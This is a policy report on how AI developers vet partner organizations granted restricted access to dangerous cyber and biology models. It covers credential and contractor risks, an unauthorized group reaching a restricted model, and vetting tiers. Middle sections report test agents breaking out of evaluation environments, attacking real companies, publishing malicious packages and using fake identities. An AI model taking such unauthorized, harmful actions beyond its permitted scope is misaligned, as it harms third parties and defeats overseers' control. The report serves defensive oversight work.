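# Vetting the security of organizations given access to dangerous AI models

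## What partners receive and how it can go wrong

Since 2025, the companies that build the most capable AI models have withheld some of them from the public while giving selected outside organizations access. In this report, the developer is the company that builds a model and decides who may use it, and a partner is an outside organization it gives access to, such as a bank, a penetration-testing firm or a university laboratory. The two need not have a joint business. Partners get restricted access, which means they can use a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, that the public cannot. The developer then relies on each partner's passwords, staff and contractors to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, so it needs a way to check that this reliance is justified.

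The capability is dangerous because it is dual use. A defender needs a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, to confirm that a patch holds, and an intruder can use the same code unchanged. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) compares how the models respond at different levels of access. Standard GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and offered a harmless scanner instead. The same model wrote the exploit and instructions for using it under OpenAI's program for verified defenders. It still refused to run the exploit against a live web address, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built the attack and compromised a test service. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and does not present it as a much stronger model.

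Anthropic separates public and restricted access in a similar way. Its public model, Claude Fable 5.2, and its restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Only the safeguards and the list of approved accounts keep the public from using the restricted capabilities, so anyone who gets into an approved account can use them.

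Biology poses the same problem. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed to bind to 12 chosen targets did so in laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. Designing such proteins is the first step toward many medicines. Anthropic worries that the same skill could help someone make a weapon, so it blocks professional biology and drug-development queries on its public Fable models.

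Developers share these models so that defenders can repair their software before comparable models become widely available. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Roughly 50 initial partners had already used the restricted model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. The case for sharing is good as long as the head start is real and the partners repair what they find. But every organization admitted adds another place from which the capability can escape.

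### The programs so far

- 2025: OpenAI offered a less restricted model to selected life-science institutions. Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company weighs an applicant's biosafety and security controls and the intended use.
- February 5, 2026: OpenAI carried the idea over to security work in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex.
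- April 2026: Anthropic launched *Project Glasswing*, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The company also put a life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, behind vetting, as R&D World reported.
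- June 2026: Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. A presidential order asked developers to show certain models to the US government up to 30 days before other trusted partners, on a voluntary basis. The government then used export controls to suspend access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic later restored for a set of US organizations.
- August 2026: OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber through a restricted tier for vetted defenders, which Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, describes. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in a life-sciences program that it runs with the US government.
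- October and November 2026: Anthropic opened Mythos models to applicants through its *Cyber Verification Program*, and then offered Mythos 5.2 through both the cyber and the life-sciences program.

In six months, Anthropic went from choosing about 50 organizations, most of them well known in technology, to taking applications. Even independent researchers can now apply for the lowest tier.

### From a finished finding to a copy of the model

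Partners can receive several forms of access, the narrowest of which gives them only a result. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code with a Mythos model and returns each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but the customer never writes a prompt for Mythos. Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user can talk to the model directly and steer it, and that a user who receives only a patch or an alert cannot ask for an exploit. Security vendors can also offer results without direct model access through their own products. OpenAI began a program for this in June, Axios reported in *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The protection then depends on whether the vendor's interface keeps customers from reaching the model behind it.

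A hosted model gives the partner much more. The partner's staff write their own prompts and keep the answers, while the model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. The developer can still refuse some requests, keep records and close the account. It can also lower its safeguards selectively. Anthropic's cyber program, for example, relaxes only the cyber safeguards, not those for biology.

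The next step is to let the partner run the model as an agent, which uses tools such as a command line, code repositories or a network connection over many steps without a person approving each one. The partner holds no more of the model than before, but the model can reach more systems. The partner decides which ones when it configures the test network and hands out credentials. An agent also reads material written by strangers, who can hide instructions in it, a technique known as prompt injection. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security Labs showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send private data to an outside server.

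The last thing a partner can receive is a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on private hardware, remove its safeguards with further training and share it, and the developer can neither monitor this use nor revoke access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, cites the standard example. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The OpenAI and Anthropic programs above let partners use hosted models without giving them the weights. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes need to see inside a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models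 for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), proposes a controlled interface that exposes some internal signals and keeps the weights at the developer.

### How control is lost

The simplest way for access to go wrong is for someone to steal a credential. A thief who has the key of a partner's engineer can use a hosted model as if they were that engineer. Hurel and colleagues cite an August 2025 case in which attackers stole the access tokens of Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases at Salesforce. The attackers didn't need the companies' own passwords. They used the tokens to copy large volumes of the companies' data, which they searched for more credentials, such as keys to Amazon's cloud. A forgotten account can lead to similar damage if it still works after the project ends and nobody is monitoring it.

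An insider, such as an employee, is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose access someone else takes over. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with economic espionage over information about the company's AI data centers, but that case concerns trade secrets, not use of a model. Charnock and colleagues describe a more relevant but hypothetical danger, in which a malicious evaluator carries out a cyberattack using a version of the model that never refuses requests. Such a person would log in from the right device with the right password. Only the content of the requests might look suspicious, and even that might not, because penetration testers routinely ask for exploits.

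Partners and developers also have suppliers. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reportedly reached Mythos Preview on the day Project Glasswing began, through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. A developer may vet a partner carefully and still know nothing about the outside firms that supply the partner's staff.

Resale is a related problem, though it can happen openly. A security firm with restricted access will naturally want to use it for clients. If those clients can prompt the model, the firm has in effect admitted them to the program without vetting. Anthropic therefore requires separate approval for each outside service. A firm's staff may use the model on a client's behalf and deliver reviewed results. A firm may also build a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let customers write prompts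 are not yet eligible, and a firm can be removed from the program for serving customers without approval.

Outputs can leak even if nobody breaks into the account. An exploit works without the model that wrote it, and a list of unrepaired flaws shows an attacker where to begin. Anthropic says that the bottleneck in security has moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and repairing them, so partners are accumulating dangerous files faster than they can make them harmless, which increases the risk. Giving partners only finished findings is the safest form of access if the worry is someone steering the model, but it doesn't protect against leaks. Closing an account doesn't either, because the partner still has the files.

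In the last case, nobody intends harm. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model) had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI reported a breakout by its own models. Anthropic blamed the break-ins on a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet, Axios reported. By September there were four known incidents, all of which Anthropic said took place in tests built by one outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they ran without their usual cyber safeguards,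 as is normal for such tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions even though testers had given it internet access on purpose. Fixing the network settings would therefore not have been enough.

### RUSI's map of access and risk

The RUSI researchers tried to put such dangers in order. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all, with financial support from Google. Their taxonomy has seven categories:

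- model theft, either by copying the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers
- capability reconstruction, where someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model
- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden behavior
- jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise
- access persistence, meaning access that continues after its authorization has ended

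Weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, stands apart as a possible outcome of the others.

Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each danger. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism of the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access clearly helps, and "low" means it contributes indirectly. The matrix covers evaluators, not customers, so its types of access only roughly match the forms above. The match is loosest in the first row, because evaluation results describe the model itself, while a partner's findings describe flaws in software.

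| What the partner holds | Nearest type in the matrix | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished findings | Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction, jailbreak, credential compromise |
| Hosted model | Query and inference | Jailbreak | Model theft, weaponisation, credential compromise, access persistence |
| Agent with tools | Environment and scaffolding | Access persistence | Jailbreak |
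| Weights, to read | Model internals (read) | Model theft, accidental exposure | Capability reconstruction, jailbreak, weaponisation, credential compromise |
| Weights, to alter | Model internals (write) | Model manipulation, jailbreak, weaponisation, access persistence | Model theft, accidental exposure, credential compromise |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings only indicative, and two of them look too low for partners. The first is the rating for weaponisation through a hosted model. An evaluator with ordinary query access must first get around the safeguards, which is why jailbreaks rate high. But a partner in a cyber program already has many of those safeguards lifted, so a thief or an insider can go straight to the harmful use.

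The second is the row for agents, which has no rating for weaponisation or accidental exposure. The researchers deliberately considered only human actions, not misbehavior by the model. They published in May 2026, two months before the disclosures about escaped test agents, and their ratings do not cover that kind of incident.

They conclude that compromised credentials and lingering access make nearly every other danger worse, whatever the form of access, and this applies unchanged to partners. A developer therefore has reason to ask about login security and prompt removal of old accounts even when a partner sees only finished findings.

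### The seller vets the buyer

Companies have long checked the security of their vendors. A hospital that buys software sends the vendor a questionnaire and asks for an audit report, because the vendor will hold the hospital's data. When a company restricts access to a dangerous AI model, the seller has to check the organizations that will use it. Anthropic required each of the 150 organizations it added in June to meet its security requirements before getting access, and OpenAI requires applicants to its biology program to have a verifiable identity, affiliation and authority to apply.

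The incentives that make ordinary supplier checks work are weaker when an AI developer vets its partners. A hospital that chooses a careless vendor suffers for it, but if an exploit leaks from a partner, the victims may be other users of the same software who had no part in the agreement. A buyer also has a manageable list of important suppliers, whereas Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will likely need the most advanced cyber capabilities.

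A developer facing that many applicants will be tempted to rely on attestation, which takes the least work. An attestation is an organization's formal statement that it meets a requirement, made without outside proof. OpenAI lets organizations attest that their login system resists phishing. The more demanding alternative is independent assessment, in which a qualified outside body examines evidence that the controls exist and work. The difference matters most for a partner that is mistaken about its own security, since it can sign a false attestation in good faith.

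Customers still vet the developer's security, and their demands can conflict with the developer's need to monitor them. Careful buyers often insist on zero data retention (ZDR), which means the developer does not store prompts and responses after processing them. This is a sensible way for a bank to protect itself against a leak at the developer, but it also removes the records that would reveal misuse. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default and is preparing a system that leaves the records in the customer's own cloud. For now, eligible cyber partners that already had ZDR can keep it for Mythos 5.2.

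## How outsiders reached a restricted model in 2026

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, the same date as its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). That day, a handful of people in a private online forum began using the model without permission, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They had used it regularly for two weeks by the time the story appeared on April 21. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) also mentions screenshots and a live demonstration, so the group very likely had some form of access. How the group got in is less certain, because that information comes mostly from one person.

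### The route in

The group shared a channel on the chat service Discord, where members looked for information about unreleased AI models. They used bots to search sites such as GitHub for details that developers had left exposed, according to the extract from the Bloomberg story in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. One member had done contract work for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models, and so had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software. The wording of the extract suggests that this member was Bloomberg's source, and so would have had a reason to make the episode sound harmless.

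The group still had to find Mythos, so it guessed the model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. The source said that details of this format had come out in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI and works with several leading developers. The leaked details apparently helped someone who already had a login find Mythos, but they didn't give access on their own. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the break-in took only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess".

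Reports differ on what the group guessed. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes a web address. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) cites an executive at another security company who says that users reportedly just changed a model name, but this is hearsay. In either case, a system that checked each account against a list of people approved for Mythos would have blocked the contractor despite a correct guess. If the reported account is right, either the vendor system did not make this check or the contractor's permission was broad enough to pass it.

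The source told Bloomberg that the group wanted to play with new models and did not want to do damage. Members asked Mythos for things like simple websites and avoided cybersecurity prompts, hoping Anthropic would not notice them. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic confirmed much less than this. A spokesperson told AFP that the company was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (*Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model*, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no breach outside that environment and no harm to its own systems, and that it uses a small number of such vendors to develop its models. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit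 by Access Claim* cites unnamed sources who said the activity took place on an external development platform, separate from the interface that paying customers use.

Anthropic acknowledged a report and said what kind of system it concerned. It did not confirm the Discord group, the contractor's permission, the guess, the link to Mercor or the claim of access from the first day. Techopedia noted that the company also had not said whether anyone had removed data.

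The investigation's findings remain unclear. On April 23, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) still described the group as having access, based on the Bloomberg report. Anthropic's long August 31 post about its security work since early April doesn't mention the case.

### The developer's own suppliers

The group reportedly got in through a firm that worked for Anthropic, with no Glasswing member at fault. Even perfect vetting of every bank and software company in the program would have left this route open, because the contractor's employer never applied to join. Vetting has to start from a list of everyone who can reach the model, including the firms a developer hires to test and train it. The Mercor case extends the scope of vetting slightly, to suppliers that may have no access to a restricted model but hold clues about how to find it.

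Contractors may also work with fewer safeguards than customers do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one such gap in biology. Attackers also already target evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its API keys, which let software call a model, and used up a substantial amount of credit. The key worked only for public models, and the theft of a key to an unreleased model would have been far more serious. In May, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information in either case.

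Leaks could still come from program members. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the member companies probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak nearly inevitable. His point about the number of people is fair, but the April case is poor evidence for it because that leak came from outside those companies.

### Where the chain could have broken

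The table takes the reported account as true and sets a control against each step.

| Reported step | Control that would have stopped or limited it | Who could have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor's breach revealed how Anthropic names or places its models | Give suppliers fewer technical details, and change the format after a leak | Mercor and Anthropic |
| A contractor had permission to use evaluation systems | Limit permission to the current assignment and end it with the work | The contractor's employer and Anthropic |
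| The group guessed where Mythos was | Check every account against a list of approved users for each model | Anthropic, or the vendor if it ran the login system |
| Other people used the contractor's access | Tie the login to one person's device, and supervise staff who hold it | The contractor's employer |
| The group used Mythos for two weeks without attracting attention | Raise an alert when an unapproved account reaches the model, whatever it asks | Anthropic |

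The per-model check would have helped most, since it works even when the intruder has a real login and the right address. Unpredictable addresses, one of the measures Underhill recommends, are easy to set up but offer no protection once somebody leaks them. Binding each login to a device is better because it stops contractors from sharing passwords, though a contractor could still type prompts for friends. Short-lived credentials and limits on the number of users would also have reduced the damage.

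Anthropic needed to notice who was sending the requests, because screening prompts for dangerous content would not have flagged a request for a simple website.

### When the models got out

In April, people got into a vendor's system, whereas the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July 30 and September 9 involved its own models getting out of a vendor's tests. Anthropic identified the vendor in those four incidents as Irregular, which builds cybersecurity tests for AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added the fourth incident, which dates from January.

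Anthropic shared responsibility with Irregular. It supplied the prompts that wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and by its own account neither company knew that the connection was open. In the January case, the model had made its target unreachable and tried to stop. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a fault in its own test software kept the model from quitting. The model tried to stop seven more times, then searched elsewhere and broke into a third party's machine.

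Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped after concluding that the target was real. According to Anthropic, the models in these three cases needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

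*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub in the separate test that the UK AI Security Institute ran itself, and that Anthropic later called the model's behavior severe. OpenAI's models had escaped differently, by exploiting an unknown flaw in a sealed test environment, and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

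In July Anthropic regarded its first three incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A partner that runs such a model without safeguards can't rely on it to stay inside the test environment, so the partner has to keep that environment isolated.

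The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) treats the four incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. That description fits the incidents involving open connections, but not the British test, where the network worked as intended. It also fits Anthropic's admission about its priorities. In the spring, the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but the effort had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment for containment.

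Anthropic has since asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Block internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Keep API keys outside the test environment.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent that gets stuck tends to look for targets elsewhere.
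- State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

These commitments would have addressed much of what went wrong at Irregular. But they are only attestations until someone checks that they are being met, and Anthropic did not explain in the August post how it would check. It was then still working on similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5 in their own defensive work.

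### How the cases came to light

Anthropic began searching its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own breakout. The two victims that Anthropic had contacted by July 30 had noticed nothing. The first search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering files for METR. The set included the transcript of the January intrusion, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other case of similar or greater severity. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

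US Representative Casar (2026) argued in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before July 23, and whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Casar had asked the same question in August and received no answer.

The April case became public because someone talked to a reporter. Known cases come from intruders who talked or from tests that left full transcripts, and a careful thief using a valid account at a Glasswing company might not talk or leave a transcript. The number of known cases is therefore a poor measure of how often restricted models are misused, and the lack of public reports about program members is weak evidence that their controls work. Lindner took the Discord group's success to mean that China must already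 have access too, but that is a guess that can't be confirmed or ruled out from the public record.

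## How developers decide who qualifies

A careful thief with a valid account at a member company is hard to notice, so it matters a lot which organizations get accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI follow roughly the same steps to vet applicants. They establish who the applicant is and why it wants the model, look for signs that its staff can do the work, and ask how it would protect its access. Then they decide, sometimes together with the US government. Anthropic has published its requirements in more detail than OpenAI, so it is easier to judge how much each of its steps proves.

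### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran the original Cyber Verification Program alongside Project Glasswing. The verification program let vetted security teams use the Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable at cyber work than Mythos, with fewer safeguards. Anthropic merged the two programs on October 6, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The merged program has three tiers, which all include Mythos but differ in the kinds of work Anthropic unblocks.

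| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
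| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

A red team imitates attackers to test defenses. The Specialized tier is for red teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Anthropic expects Defense Access to be enough for most infrastructure operators, so running a power grid does not by itself qualify an applicant. An applicant has to show that it is authorized to test such systems and list the tasks it can't complete in the Red Team tier. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference.

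Claims Journal reports that existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier. This tier, the least restricted, therefore starts with organizations that Anthropic chose before it published these criteria.

### From identity to competence

An individual applicant shows Anthropic a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and only an owner or administrator of its account can apply. Customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider run a command inside their cloud account to prove that they control it. Approval covers only the account that applied, not a company's other Claude accounts.

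These checks connect an account to a legal person, which deters anonymous applicants and gives Anthropic someone to hold responsible. They reveal much less about the individual users. An in-house red team gives its name, its lead and an approximate headcount, and the partner's administrator then adds the users. Those users must belong to the team named in the application, but Anthropic's published requirements don't include a list of members or an identity check on each one. Anthropic therefore relies on the partner to keep out people like those who reportedly used a contractor's access in April.

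Next, the applicant describes its security work and how it would use Claude. Red teams inside companies and governments also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic can judge whether the description is plausible and later compare it with actual use. A criminal can write a plausible description, so this step does little on its own.

For competence, Anthropic asks for outside evidence, though not from applicants for Defense Access. What it accepts for Red Team Access depends on the applicant:

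- **An in-house red team** documents its organization's security program with the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II audit report, or a bug bounty program that has paid outsiders for reporting flaws for at least a year. It also needs one proof of skill: testers with certifications such as OSCP, public research or talks, or a redacted test report. Operators of critical infrastructure can cite a security obligation from their sector in place of the certificate, and they add their listing in the sector's registry.
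- **A government red team** gives the same details about the team and the same proof of skill. It doesn't have to document a security program.
- **A penetration testing firm** needs only one proof in its own name. It can be authorized to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, or have a recent credit there for finding one. Full membership in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams also counts, as does a testing accreditation such as CREST.
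- **A smaller firm without any of those** must have been in business for at least a year, by its registration, and have public information about its services and at least two certified testers. It also supplies a redacted statement of work, a test report or a client reference from the past 12 months.

This should keep out amateurs and most invented companies. Anthropic also prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a certification directory, and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. But skill doesn't reliably show that an organization is trustworthy, since a criminal group may have excellent testers.

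The list is also oddly lenient toward testing firms. A bank's red team has to document the bank's own security program, while a testing firm can qualify with a single CVE credit. The credit shows that the firm found a flaw in someone's software, but Anthropic has only the firm's word that it protects its own laptops.

### What Anthropic can confirm

A control is a specific security measure, such as multi-factor authentication (MFA). Anthropic asks for more controls in the higher tiers, but it can confirm only some of them. The table sorts the main requirements by how Anthropic knows that a partner meets them.

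| Basis | Requirements |
|---|---|
| The platform enforces it | Caps of 75 and 25 users; a separate workspace for restricted access; limits on API keys |
| Documents support it | Identity or business registration; the security program of an in-house red team; competence for Red Team Access |
| The partner only attests to it, all tiers | MFA, which must resist phishing in the upper two tiers |
| The partner only attests to it, Red Team and Specialized | Company-domain accounts; organization-controlled devices; outbound network controls; background checks |
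| The partner only attests to it, Specialized | Single sign-on; managed devices with malware protection |

Claude Console, the site where customers manage their API access, enforces some of the requirements. Every administrator counts toward the cap, and a partner that exceeds it loses restricted access in all its workspaces until it removes someone. Applicants for the upper tiers attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but the Console is stricter and keeps a workspace inactive until they turn the keys off altogether.

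Defense Access will also tighten its login requirements after December 15, 2026. Until then, it allows ordinary MFA and API keys that expire within seven days. Afterward, partners must attest that they use phishing-resistant MFA, which binds the login to a device or hardware key so that a fake login page can't capture a reusable secret. The Console will also stop accepting API keys. Anthropic instead recommends workload identity federation, which gives software short-lived credentials once it has proved where it runs.

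Background checks fall in the weakest category. Only partners in the upper two tiers attest to them, and Anthropic does not define what a check must cover or ask for a record of one. A firm that searches criminal records in every country where an employee has lived and a firm that phones a former employer could both sign the attestation. This is a serious gap because nothing on Anthropic's platform would reveal a missing background check, whereas Anthropic could in principle detect a missing hardware key from how users log in. Defense Access requires no background checks, although it includes Mythos and has no default limit on users. On a Team plan, one of Anthropic's subscriptions for groups, approval automatically extends to every user.

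### The decision and approval for clients

If an applicant for an upper tier qualifies only for a lower one, Anthropic grants the lower tier while it reviews the rest. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Approval covers a partner's own systems and independent bug hunting. Client work needs separate approval. To apply, a security firm explains how the service works, who operates the model and what clients receive. It also names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Products that clients use themselves can get approval only at the Defense level and only with data retention on.

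A company that relies on outside testers can't add them to its account, because Anthropic wants the testing firm to submit its own application. This rule addresses part of the supplier problem that the April case exposed, at least for suppliers the partner discloses.

### OpenAI's cyber program

In August 2026 OpenAI split its Trusted Access for Cyber program, now called Daybreak, into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, OpenAI, 2026). Daybreak Blue removes some safeguards from general-purpose models for defensive work. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity. In an internal test, GPT-5.6-Cyber under Red completed 95.0% of requests for advanced techniques such as bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, so the decision about who gets Red matters most for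 misuse.

Individuals can apply only for Blue, though OpenAI has made some exceptions. Organizations follow a sequence that OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* lays out:

1. The organization fills in an intake form, which one of its administrators must submit.
2. Persona, an identity-verification company, carries out a "Know Your Business" check to confirm that the organization is what it claims to be.
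3. OpenAI reviews eligibility and suitability internally.
4. OpenAI decides which tier and models the organization gets, and for which users and projects.
5. The organization's administrator switches the access on. As a test, OpenAI suggests asking the model for a working exploit of a published flaw in React.

OpenAI publishes much less than Anthropic about what happens at the third step. It says it considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor favors organizations whose work protects many others, which makes sense if every admission carries some risk. But a testing firm can't tell from these factors whether a CREST accreditation would be enough, or even necessary. Buying other OpenAI services doesn't guarantee admission.

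OpenAI is stronger on verifying login security, at least for individuals. Individuals go through a government ID check and know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also register a physical security key. During registration, the key sends signed information about its model, which lets OpenAI reject keys that don't meet its standard. Individuals who no longer have a qualifying key can lose access.

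OpenAI accepts an organization's attestation that it uses phishing-resistant logins, but adds requirements for more dangerous models. Organizations with access to Daybreak Red must enforce single sign-on. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval, and OpenAI makes it available only after verifying the organization's security setup. By default, API requests to that model must come from approved internet addresses.

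Like Anthropic, OpenAI keeps work for clients separate. Daybreak is for internal use only, and security firms that serve customers apply to a partner program, which OpenAI describes in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. In the Daybreak application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that the measures will probably not prevent all misuse. It relies on them along with its other safeguards.

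### OpenAI's biology programs

In biology, OpenAI relies even more on choosing whom to admit. It trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the access program the "primary safeguard". The model still refuses requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. But OpenAI doesn't use an automated monitor to block the model's unsafe answers in real time, although it does for its widely available flagship models. If OpenAI admits the wrong laboratory, monitoring may reveal the mistake only after the model has answered.

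OpenAI reviews four things before granting access:

- a legitimate mission in the life sciences or a related field
- a credible use for the model
- appropriate governance of the research and of daily operations
- the ability to control who uses the model

Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening. Government bodies have their own route for work such as preparing for epidemics or assessing biological threats.

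Once admitted, the organization must limit the model to people who need it, give each of them no more access than necessary, and end that access when they no longer need it. It also needs controls against insider risk. These are good criteria, and governance belongs among them because a university that already reviews dangerous experiments has people who can question a strange request. However, OpenAI describes the criteria only in general terms in the system card, so a laboratory can't tell from it which committee approval or certificate would count as adequate governance.

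A second program covers OpenAI's mainline models. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the proposed research must fit the institution's mission, so a logistics company that wanted to study viruses would have to explain why. On the form, applicants also attest that they have channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The form mentions background checks too, but only "where appropriate". The applicant's answers become part of the contract.

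Neither company has published a way of confirming that partners screen their staff. This omission may matter more in biology, because a trained scientist with legitimate access needs less help from the model than an outsider would.

### The government's part

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers and the government would jointly select "trusted partners" for early access to the most cyber-capable models. The purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order does not define a trusted partner or set criteria for becoming one. It calls for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections when the government itself receives a model early, but sets no comparable conditions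 for the partners that receive it next.

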